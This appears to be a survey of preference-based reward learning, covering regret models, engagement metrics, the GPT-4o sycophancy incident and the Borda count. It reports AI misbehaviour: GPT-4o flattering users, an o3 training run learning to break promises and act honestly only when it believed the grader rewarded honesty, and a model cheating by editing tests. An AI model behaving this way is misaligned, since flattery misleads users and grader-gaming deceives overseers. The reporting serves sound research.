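V is the value of a state if the agent acts as well as possible from there. In a made-up example, the first car starts from safety (V = 0), collects no penalty and ends where a crash worth −100 is inevitable. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts where a scrape worth −1 is the best possible outcome, takes the scrape and ends in safety. Its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The Bradley-Terry formula is then applied to regret, so the evaluator is more likely to prefer the car with the lower regret.

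When an action's effects are uncertain, Knox and colleagues compare its expected value with that of the best available action, which removes luck from the judgement. Buying a lottery ticket that costs more than it pays on average counts as a mistake, even in a clip where the ticket wins. People may not always judge this way. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that instructions and interface design influence which one they judge.

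The choice of model also affects what a learner can find out. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0 or gamble on a coin toss that gives −10 for a loss. The gamble is worth taking if a win gives 11, but not if it gives 9. A person who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above the sure thing and the sure thing above losing in both cases, so her answers don't show whether the agent should gamble. A person who compares regret favours the better action, even in a clip where it turned out badly. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons by summed reward can fail to do so when they contain no errors, when tasks vary in length, or when each clip is a single step and the discount factor is unknown.

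The proof works because a clip has zero regret exactly when the behaviour in it is optimal. An evaluator who follows the model must therefore recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. That is plausible for steering away from a wall, but much less plausible for a long piece of software. In a grid-world delivery task with crowd workers, the regret model predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, and it led to policies that scored higher on the task's true reward.

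### Mistaking a promising position for a goal

If people look ahead but the learner assumes they don't, the learner will mistake steps towards the goal for the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

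The formal example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with reward −1, and then the goal, which has a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. Let M be 100, and suppose each attempt to leave the common state has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. An agent that keeps heading for the goal averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5, because people were pleased to see the agent get that far. Under the learned reward, staying there forever earns 5 per step, while continuing to pursue the goal averages about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

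Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing between reward and expected future value, however small, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. They also show how the mixing arises when people compare single moves by the reward so far plus the value of where the agent ends up, but the learner assumes they consider only reward. With unlimited data, the learned reward is then the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, that learned reward produces the worst policy for any M much above 1.

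The theorems about the worst policy cover only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, fits because finishing the level ends the game. Agents trained on learned rewards stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. A hypothetical AI therapist might do something similar with a patient who washes his hands compulsively. The therapist earns reward when the patient makes progress by resisting the urge for short periods, but earns nothing more once the patient is cured and leaves.

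An agent can get stuck on an intermediate step even if its raters did not look ahead. In the gardening game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to test reward repair, RLHF without a written reward learned to reward every entry into a cell with a tomato plant, although only the first visit waters it. The agent kept looping at one plant, even though the simulated raters had judged clips by the true reward, without looking ahead.

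Mistaking regret for reward is less dangerous in theory. Under negative regret, the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score below 0, so the best policy doesn't change. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. According to Marklund and colleagues, agents did poorly in practice when the learned scores were only approximately right. A small error is enough to cause this if it makes the total score around a loop positive, because the agent can then keep gaining by repeating the loop forever.

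One remedy is to model explicitly how people look ahead when they judge a clip. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) score each clip by its summed reward plus V(end), the value expected after the clip ends, and the learner estimates both the reward function and V from people's choices. If two clips have the same starting point and predictable effects, V(start) cancels, so this score gives the same predictions as regret, provided that V assumes the best possible continuation. Marklund and colleagues doubt that a learner can separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example an imperfect separation gives no protection.

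*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models. Someone who reads half of a solution judges it partly by where it seems to be going. The paper's method, RePO, adds to direct preference optimisation a term that measures how far the rest of an answer departs from what the best policy would write. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, a model with 4 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.1% after RePO, against 32.9% after direct preference optimisation. A rival method based on how people weigh gains and losses scored 52.3% on AlpacaEval 2 but beat RePO on a second benchmark, by 63.9% to 60.1%.

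Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions to maths problems and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Training on this extra data raised the accuracy of direct preference optimisation on school maths problems from 72.6% to 77.7% for a smaller model and left RePO at about 80%. They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished work as worse. But in their main results, direct preference optimisation scores 77.3% with the same model and benchmark without the extra data, so much of the apparent gain may reflect a weaker baseline. The results suggest that regret is a useful training objective, but they don't show whether people judge text this way, because the training preferences were synthetic or based on whether an answer was correct.

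### What the evaluator expects the system to be capable of

The regret model assumes that evaluators imagine a perfect continuation. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) instead assume that evaluators imagine the continuation they expect from the particular agent. Suppose a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver and much worse for a clumsy one. An evaluator who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the clip of the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may drive off the edge.

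They first simulated this on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random. When half its moves were random, the average return was −8.45 if the simulated evaluator assumed a perfect agent and −7.36 if she assumed the true error rate. But when a tenth of the moves were random, assuming the true rate did worse, with an average return of 1.47 compared with 3.11 for assuming a perfect agent.

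Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect people's real preferences. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car that obeyed the traffic laws, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

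Even a small effect matters for goal inference because the clips and the instructions to prefer better driving had not changed, so a learner that ignores evaluators' beliefs would conclude that one group cares more about safety. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling evaluators about the system's known limitations, or showing them its current behaviour at intervals during training. However, the belief that would produce the best results is about how well the system will perform after training, which depends partly on the feedback the evaluators are about to give.

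## Users whose immediate approval conflicts with their considered judgement

People can also approve of an answer while reading it and think worse of it later, even when they have seen all of it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

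OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It gave a more detailed account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

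OpenAI tentatively attributes the flattery to the combined changes, which it believes weakened the main reward signal that had limited flattery. It thinks the thumbs data probably increased it further, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had increased flattery in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, a test that would have shown how much that signal mattered.

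The events before the release are better established. Standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

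The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An update that earns more thumbs-up by flattering people will look good in both training and the trial. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery, planned a trial stage for volunteers, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but did not explain how it would measure this.

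### Two selves behind the same clicks

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can mistake heavy use for a sign that users are getting what they want. The paper starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the bowl whether she wants more chips or wants him to take them away.

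In the model, a user watches a series of items, such as videos. After each one, there is a probability p that her impulsive self goes straight on to the next. Otherwise her reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. This gives

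expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items she keeps watching after that, which give her no value and each subtract W. Her reflective self foresees this, as Beth foresaw the donuts, and she stays away if the net value is negative.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

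| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Much harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

Two of these changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14. One raises the net value from 5 to 7 and the other lowers it to 1, but a platform that records only session length can't distinguish them. If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/6, when they average 15 items and have no net value to her. Any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the longest sessions leave the user with a net value of zero. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

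Content that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v = 1.5 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a net value of 9.7. A platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.93, where she watches 24 items and again gains nothing.

Return visits are better evidence, because in this model only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the net value isn't negative. The user who gains 1 and the user who gains 7 both come back, so long-term use is a weak measure of long-term satisfaction.

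### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how far the two kinds of preference diverge on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. At the same time, the researchers retrieved from Twitter's data service the ten most recent tweets by accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet. The chronological list let the researchers separate the effect of this ranking from users' choices about whom to follow.

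The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Compared with the chronological list, the engagement ranking selected angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. It also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading the political tweets it selected, users felt worse about those opponents.

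Users wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The audit is therefore good evidence of a conflict over political tweets, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people things they don't want.

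Milli and colleagues also built a third list for each user, made up of the ten tweets the user had said they most wanted out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked ones, mainly because fewer came from the user's opponents and there was less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same.

Users gave many tweets the same rating. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, that hostility fell sharply, and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. By the users' own ratings, the tweets shown were no worse, because the tie-breaking only chose between tweets they had rated equally.

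The results might differ with a larger pool of tweets, since engagement ranking had already picked about half of the tweets in this one. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. A quick survey answer about each of twenty tweets is also only slightly more considered than a click.

A platform can also change its ranking without asking users about every post. An experiment reported by Northwestern University (2026) compared engagement ranking and chronological order with a ranking that demoted very frequent posters and posts likely to be toxic. The new ranking reduced people's exposure to toxic content while preserving their enjoyment of the platform.

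### How far ahead a user must plan

A user can also try to steer a system by refusing what tempts her. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Her reflective self decides whether to play what the app recommends, and her impulsive self determines how long she listens. The app maximises listening time, so by default it recommends the singer.

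Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 9. If she refuses the singer, she loses 9 once, and from then on the app recommends calm music, which gains her 1 at every step. Refusing is worthwhile only if she plans more than 10 steps ahead, counting the refusal itself. In general, the condition is

planning horizon > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the reward from the better option and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), with γ the factor by which she discounts each further step. If the singer were worth only 5, a horizon of more than 2 steps would be enough. Steering therefore takes the most foresight when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, which is also when each bad recommendation costs her least.

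If her horizon is too short, she plays the singer every time and her total loss keeps growing. With a long enough horizon, the loss stops at a fixed amount. She needs the long horizon only when users like her are too rare to change the app's default. If they are common enough, the app recommends calm music from the start.

Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and gives the user nothing in return. Pressing it tells the app that she would rather have something else, so she no longer has to refuse the singer every time. The condition becomes

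planning horizon > (r(b) − L · r(a) + c) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here c is the penalty for pressing the button, and L is the time calm music holds her attention divided by the time the singer does. The button shortens the required horizon less when the singer is more tempting. With c at 0.5, the horizon falls from 10 steps to 6 if the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music (L = 0.5), but only to 9.6 if the singer holds it ten times as long.

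These results assume that users know what each option is worth to them and that the app knows how each type of user behaves. They also assume that users decide whether to press the button by reflection. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also take little effort to press, but a user who has just read a compliment may press one on impulse.

### A system that learns to follow its grader

Training on considered feedback doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue what the user wants. The system may instead pursue a high score from its grader, the process that rates its outputs. The two aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what users want.

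Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the two styles. Neither set of documents described how AI models respond, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The measure is

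grader gap = share of style A when the grader rewards A − share of style A when the grader rewards B

In both conditions, the users prefer the style that the grader doesn't reward. This matters because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want what it rewards, and follow the grader's preference to help them.

The researchers applied this method to four stages of one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

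They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses this. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
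|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it was more honest than the early model, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look safer. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on three other tests, the version trained to please users seemed to follow the grader slightly more. The method also detected a change in a model that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding style, the cheating model's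 average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence for growth during training comes from one run and mostly short programming tasks. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model might mean only that the documents were ineffective. The documents described an automated grader of code, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on thumbs data makes a model seek users' approval. If it does, collecting more considered ratings would improve what the model gets rewarded for, but the model would still be pursuing the rating.

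### Whether the considered judgement is the real one

Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this. Behavioural economists often treat departures from rational choice as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychology explains the shell's errors, but the theory doesn't describe how the inner agent thinks.

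Suppose a man happily watches wrestling every evening but says in a survey that he wants documentaries. His answer may express what he values, or what he thinks a respectable person would say. The wording of the question may also have shaped it. The Twitter audit gives some support to the worry that stated preferences don't always reflect what people value. An earlier theory attributed people's preference for their own group to fast, automatic choices, but the list based on what users said they wanted contained fewer tweets from their political opponents than the engagement ranking did.

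One reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends this by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes are consistent. On this view, a person's purified preferences are roughly the ones they would have if their attitudes were consistent. This avoids the implausible psychology, but it doesn't settle which preference should change. The wrestling fan could become consistent by watching documentaries or by admitting that he doesn't want to.

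The dispute is also partly about who holds the criticised view. In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Daniel Hausman, who had responded to their critique, doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

Another response is to help people make their own choices, which avoids having to decide which of their conflicting preferences are the true ones. Twitter let users switch to the chronological list, and OpenAI promised a choice of several default personalities for ChatGPT. People can choose a setting like this when nothing is tempting them. But it still gives the preferences they have when choosing it some power over the ones they have later, while using the app.

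The objection is weakest when the later judgement draws on facts the earlier one lacked. If someone gives a thumbs-up to ChatGPT's praise for her business plan and then loses her savings on the plan, she has learned that the praise was wrong. She can retract her rating without claiming that a truer self disagreed with it all along.

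## Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings merged into one score

Ratings can conflict even when every rater follows clear instructions, if those instructions differ between raters. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Each conversation ends with two candidate replies and a label for the one a rater preferred. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half.

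Suppose a user asks how to do something dangerous, and the assistant can either explain or refuse. A rater judging helpfulness prefers the explanation, and a rater judging harmlessness prefers the refusal. Both apply their criterion correctly. But if a developer merges the two sets of ratings without recording which criterion each rater used, the data contain the same pair of replies with opposite labels, and the Bradley-Terry model can treat the disagreement only as random error.

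Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing criterion hidden context. The term covers anything that affects a rater's feedback but is not in the data the system learns from, including who the rater is, what only the rater can see, and random lapses of judgement. This definition is broad enough that their results apply to nearly all preference data, but it also groups lapses with real differences in values, which need different remedies.

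### A vote that nobody announced

A reward model has to give each reply one score, whatever the hidden context was. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning then ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

Borda count of a = average over the other options b of P(a preferred to b)

This is the option's average chance of beating another option, with all the hidden contexts mixed together. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a model that can give any score to any option. It follows from a property of the Bradley-Terry fit. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each option match the wins that the option really had:

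Σ 1 / (1 + exp(s(b) − s(a))) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

Here, s is the learned score, and both sums run over the other options b. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so options with more real wins must end up with higher scores.

The paper's main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its users vote on whether they want to see information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users gain 10 from the information and the other 80% lose 1 because it wastes their time. Its average value is

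0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2

Yet 80% of users vote against it. The fitted score gap is ln(20/80), or −1.39, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

It would help if users chose more noisily. If they followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.1, 73% of the low-income users and 48% of the others would pick the information, or 53% overall. When choices are nearly random, the probability of picking an option changes almost in proportion to the difference in value between the options, so strong preferences count for more.

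The ranking can also go wrong when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct this case:

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Average chance of beating another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A beats both rivals with 60% of the votes, but B beats C with 90%, and this lopsided win puts B on top. (Majorities can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent.)

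### When the average survives

An option's value in a given context can differ from its average value. Preference learning does rank options by average value if these differences are independent across options and follow the same distribution for every option. Small differences must also be possible, which is a mild condition. Ordinary slips of judgement may meet these conditions, but the grant information doesn't, because it divides users far more than most other advice would.

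No method can always tell from comparisons alone which option has the higher average value. Suppose one of two options is worth 0 to everyone. The other might be worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, an average of +1, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, an average of −1. Raters split 50–50 in both cases, so a learner that always draws the same conclusion from the same data must be wrong in at least one of them.

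The raters in this proof make no errors. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result also holds for noisy raters, including those who follow the Bradley-Terry model. A single person's noise reveals how much she prefers one option, but that information is lost once her votes are mixed anonymously with other people's. In principle, numerical ratings would reveal the average if everyone used the scale in the same way.

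The average is a debatable target. The Borda count usually gives extreme values less weight, which hurts the low-income students but could also stop a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome. Shirali and colleagues favour the average because most other ways of combining people's rewards, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, depend on details that comparisons can't determine. They add that the choice is social and political as well as technical.

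### Rankings that depend on the losing answers

An option's Borda count also depends on what raters compared it with. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when no set of scores fits the observed choices, training finds the scores that come closest, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Changing the mix of pairs can therefore change the ranking, even with unlimited data. In one example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

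The researchers estimated how much each group of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then looked for the same effect. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each answer appeared could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top answer.

The Borda count can also favour an answer that few people really want. For example, three equally common kinds of manager might read a meeting summary. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries have the highest average value, at 1.33 each, compared with 1 for the medium one. But with β = 1, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, which each win half of their comparisons with one another.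 The medium summary therefore ranks first, although only a third of managers prefer it, and only slightly.

### A reason to vote dishonestly

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters have the same incentive. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer reply B to reply A, 45 prefer A to B, and everyone thinks C is the worst. If they all answer honestly, B wins 77.5% of its comparisons on average and A wins 72.5%. If the 45 instead choose C whenever they see it next to B, B's average falls to 55%, A's stays at 72.5%, and the system learns to produce A.

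One rater among thousands could change very little this way, so the risk is greater where raters can coordinate or where a few of them supply much of the feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether raters do this.

### Giving each answer a spread of scores

If one score hides the disagreement, a model could learn a range of scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In the first of two versions, each answer a gets a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). When a rater prefers a to b, the training loss is

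loss = −log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(…) is the probability that a score drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b. The second version, called categorical, gives each answer a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores u:

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) · p(uⱼ | b) · w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

The weight w is 1 if uᵢ is the higher score, ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise.

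Comparisons can reveal the spread because a divisive answer wins and loses in an unusual pattern. In a simulation, options numbered below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while options from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. Each of these divisive options beats every option below 0.8 about half the time, however good the other option is. No single score per option can produce this pattern, and the method correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the learned spread is accurate in general.

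A system can use the spread to be cautious. Suppose the dangerous explanation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while the refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The explanation has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −5, compared with about −0.2 for the refusal. A system that maximises the 1st percentile therefore refuses.

### Results on the merged data

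In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons and both together, starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They first measured the share of variation in scores that the visible text explains:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an answer)

With normal distributions, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the merged data. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Merging lowered r² in both versions, but a single value is hard to interpret on its own, because 0.53 came from merged data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other.

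They then gave the models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. In a separate test, they measured how often the models agreed with raters about which reply was more helpful.

| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful reply | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
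| Merged, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Merged, normal distributions | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Merged, normal distributions, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Merged, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Merged, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reward model from standard training scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. Cautious use of the categorical version cut this to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Both versions did worse than standard training when the mean score was used, so the improvement came from the caution. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train an assistant with them.

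The researchers had also altered the data to hide which criterion each rater used. In the original HH-RLHF, the two halves contain such different requests that a reward model can infer the criterion from the request. They therefore had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them only 63% of the time. Because of the relabeling, the results describe what happens when the criterion is hidden, which was much less true of the original dataset.

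A developer who knows which criterion raters used for each comparison can avoid the problem by training a separate reward model for each criterion and deciding how to combine the two. Distributional learning is for cases where nobody recorded the criterion, for instance because raters interpreted the same instructions differently.

### Keeping each person's preferences together

A separate spread for each answer doesn't show which high scores came from the same people. Suppose a robot's route can include two of three stops. Stops A and B are each worth 10 to one half of the people and 0 to the other half, and stop C is worth 0 to the first half and 10 to the second. All three stops have the same spread, but a route through A and B gives the first half 20 and the second half nothing, while a route through B and C gives each half 10. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection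 in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, though they accept that it matters little when a system chooses only one reply.

Their method, Pareto-optimal preference learning, looks for a set of complete reward functions. A reward function passes a comparison if it ranks the two options as the rater did. It is Pareto-optimal if no other reward function passes all the same comparisons and at least one more. If raters make no errors, the reward function of every hidden group is Pareto-optimal, so the search can concentrate on functions of this kind:

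1. Start with many random reward functions and put the comparisons in random order.
2. Keep only the functions that pass the first comparison, then those that also pass the second, and so on. Skip any comparison that none of the remaining functions passes.
3. Save a function that survives, and repeat with new random orders to build up a new set.
4. Change the new set slightly at random and start again.

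When two comparisons contradict each other, the earlier one in the order takes precedence, so different orders preserve the preferences of different groups. On the merged helpfulness and harmlessness data, the average of the resulting reward functions preferred the harmful reply 17.6% of the time, well below the rate under standard training. Using the 10th percentile instead of the average lowered this to 15.0%, with a helpfulness accuracy of 65.7%. This result is close to that of the cautious categorical model, which used the 1st percentile.

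Many Pareto-optimal reward functions don't represent any group's preferences. If two groups judge ten pairs of replies in opposite ways, a function that sides with the first group on five pairs and the second group on the other five can be just as Pareto-optimal as either group's own. Someone still has to find the right function for each group. In one simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did this with extra comparisons that they knew came from the same group. These amounted to about 2% of the number used for training.

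### Finding groups from a choice of three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, ask when a learner can discover the groups without such help. If each user makes only one choice between two replies, opposite tastes can cancel out. For example, if half the users like long replies and half like short ones equally strongly, comparisons between any two of a short, a medium and a long reply split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

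Asking each user to pick the best of all three replies distinguishes users who don't care about length from users who are divided over it. Users who don't care pick the medium reply a third of the time. If each step in length changes the reward by 2 units and β is 1, divided users pick it only 12% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier result from economics to show that, with unlimited users, one such choice from each is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The result requires that the reward be a weighted sum of known features, that the replies vary enough in those features, and that the replies users see not depend on their tastes. It also requires a technical condition on the distribution.

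Their training method, EM-DPO, alternates between guessing each user's group and training a language model for each group. The guess is another use of Bayes' rule:

P(user is in group k) ∝ size of group k × probability of all her choices under model k

If two groups are equally large, and each of a user's three choices has a probability of 80% under the first group's model and 40% under the second's, the odds are 8 to 1 that she belongs to the first group. Each model then trains on all users' choices, weighted by the probability that each user belongs to that model's group.

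The gains were modest. In one experiment, simulated users had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user made a single choice. EM-DPO predicted the preferences of the two opposite groups with 58.4% accuracy for both after three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% after two-way choices. Training with the true group labels and plenty of data gave 76.0% and 77.3%. In a second experiment, simulated users from four countries answered 32 questions each. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single model for two countries and less accurate for the other two.

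*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for using such structure to serve people's individual preferences. This would suit the managers who disagree about summary length. It suits harmlessness less well, because a harmful reply can hurt people other than the user who wants it. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

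### Recovering the average from unanimous votes

For a single policy, Shirali and colleagues found a way to recover the average reward when one rater of each type judges every comparison. The learner keeps only the unanimous votes. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the odds that all choose a reply rather than all reject it are e raised to the sum of their reward gaps.

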